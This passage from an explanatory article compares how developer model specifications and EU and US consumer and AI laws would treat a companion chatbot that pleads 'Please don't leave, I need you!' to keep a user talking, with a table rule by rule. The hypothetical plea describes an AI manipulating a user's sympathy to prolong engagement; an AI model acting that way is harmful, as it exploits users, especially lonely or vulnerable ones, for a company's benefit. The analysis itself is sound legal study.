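The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, say that the assistant must never try to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". The examples of steering include psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts, so this document too lists manipulation beside deception without treating either as a form of the other. The rule does not obviously cover a plea that a companion company has asked for, because the agenda is then the company's. A more directly relevant section, added in late 2025, tells the assistant to support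 users' ties to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and discourages behaviour that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance.

These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but the models do not always comply. The documents also do not bind companion chatbot companies that use other developers' models.

### One plea under each rule

Suppose Nora, an adult in good health, says goodbye to her companion chatbot, and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays for five more minutes. The table applies each rule to that reply and shows whether the answer would change if the chatbot really did need her.

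| Rule | Does it cover the plea? | Would it matter if the need were real? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, misleading practices | Only if the average consumer would probably believe it | Yes |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, aggressive practices | Probably not for one plea; more likely if the app keeps pleading | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No: five minutes is not significant harm | No |
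| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Yes if the app repeats it; perhaps otherwise, as a manipulative interface | Not for repeated pleas |
| New York and California laws | No: they require notices and safety procedures | No |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | No, but yes if Nora were a minor | Perhaps: it covers simulated distress |
| Sunstein's right | Yes in principle, if it tricks her | Yes |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if it works by exploiting her sympathy | Not under the rule about weaknesses |
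| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably, if it counts as psychological manipulation or fosters reliance | Unclear |

The rule against misleading people might not cover the plea in the first row, even though it is the clearest case of trickery among the farewell messages. The Directive assumes an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and a court might well decide that such a person would not believe a chatbot needed her. A company could then escape that rule by arguing that its plea was too obviously false to deceive anyone. It would still have to explain why the plea kept users talking, and the rule against aggressive practices allows a court to consider that the message arrived just as they were trying to leave.

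The Directive lets courts judge a practice from the perspective of a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, instead of the average consumer, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on that group. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposed replacement would add people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recently widowed user might qualify, but someone who was just lonely one evening probably would not. Domínguez de Olazábal argues, however, that loneliness and exhaustion can also change how people respond to commercial pressure.
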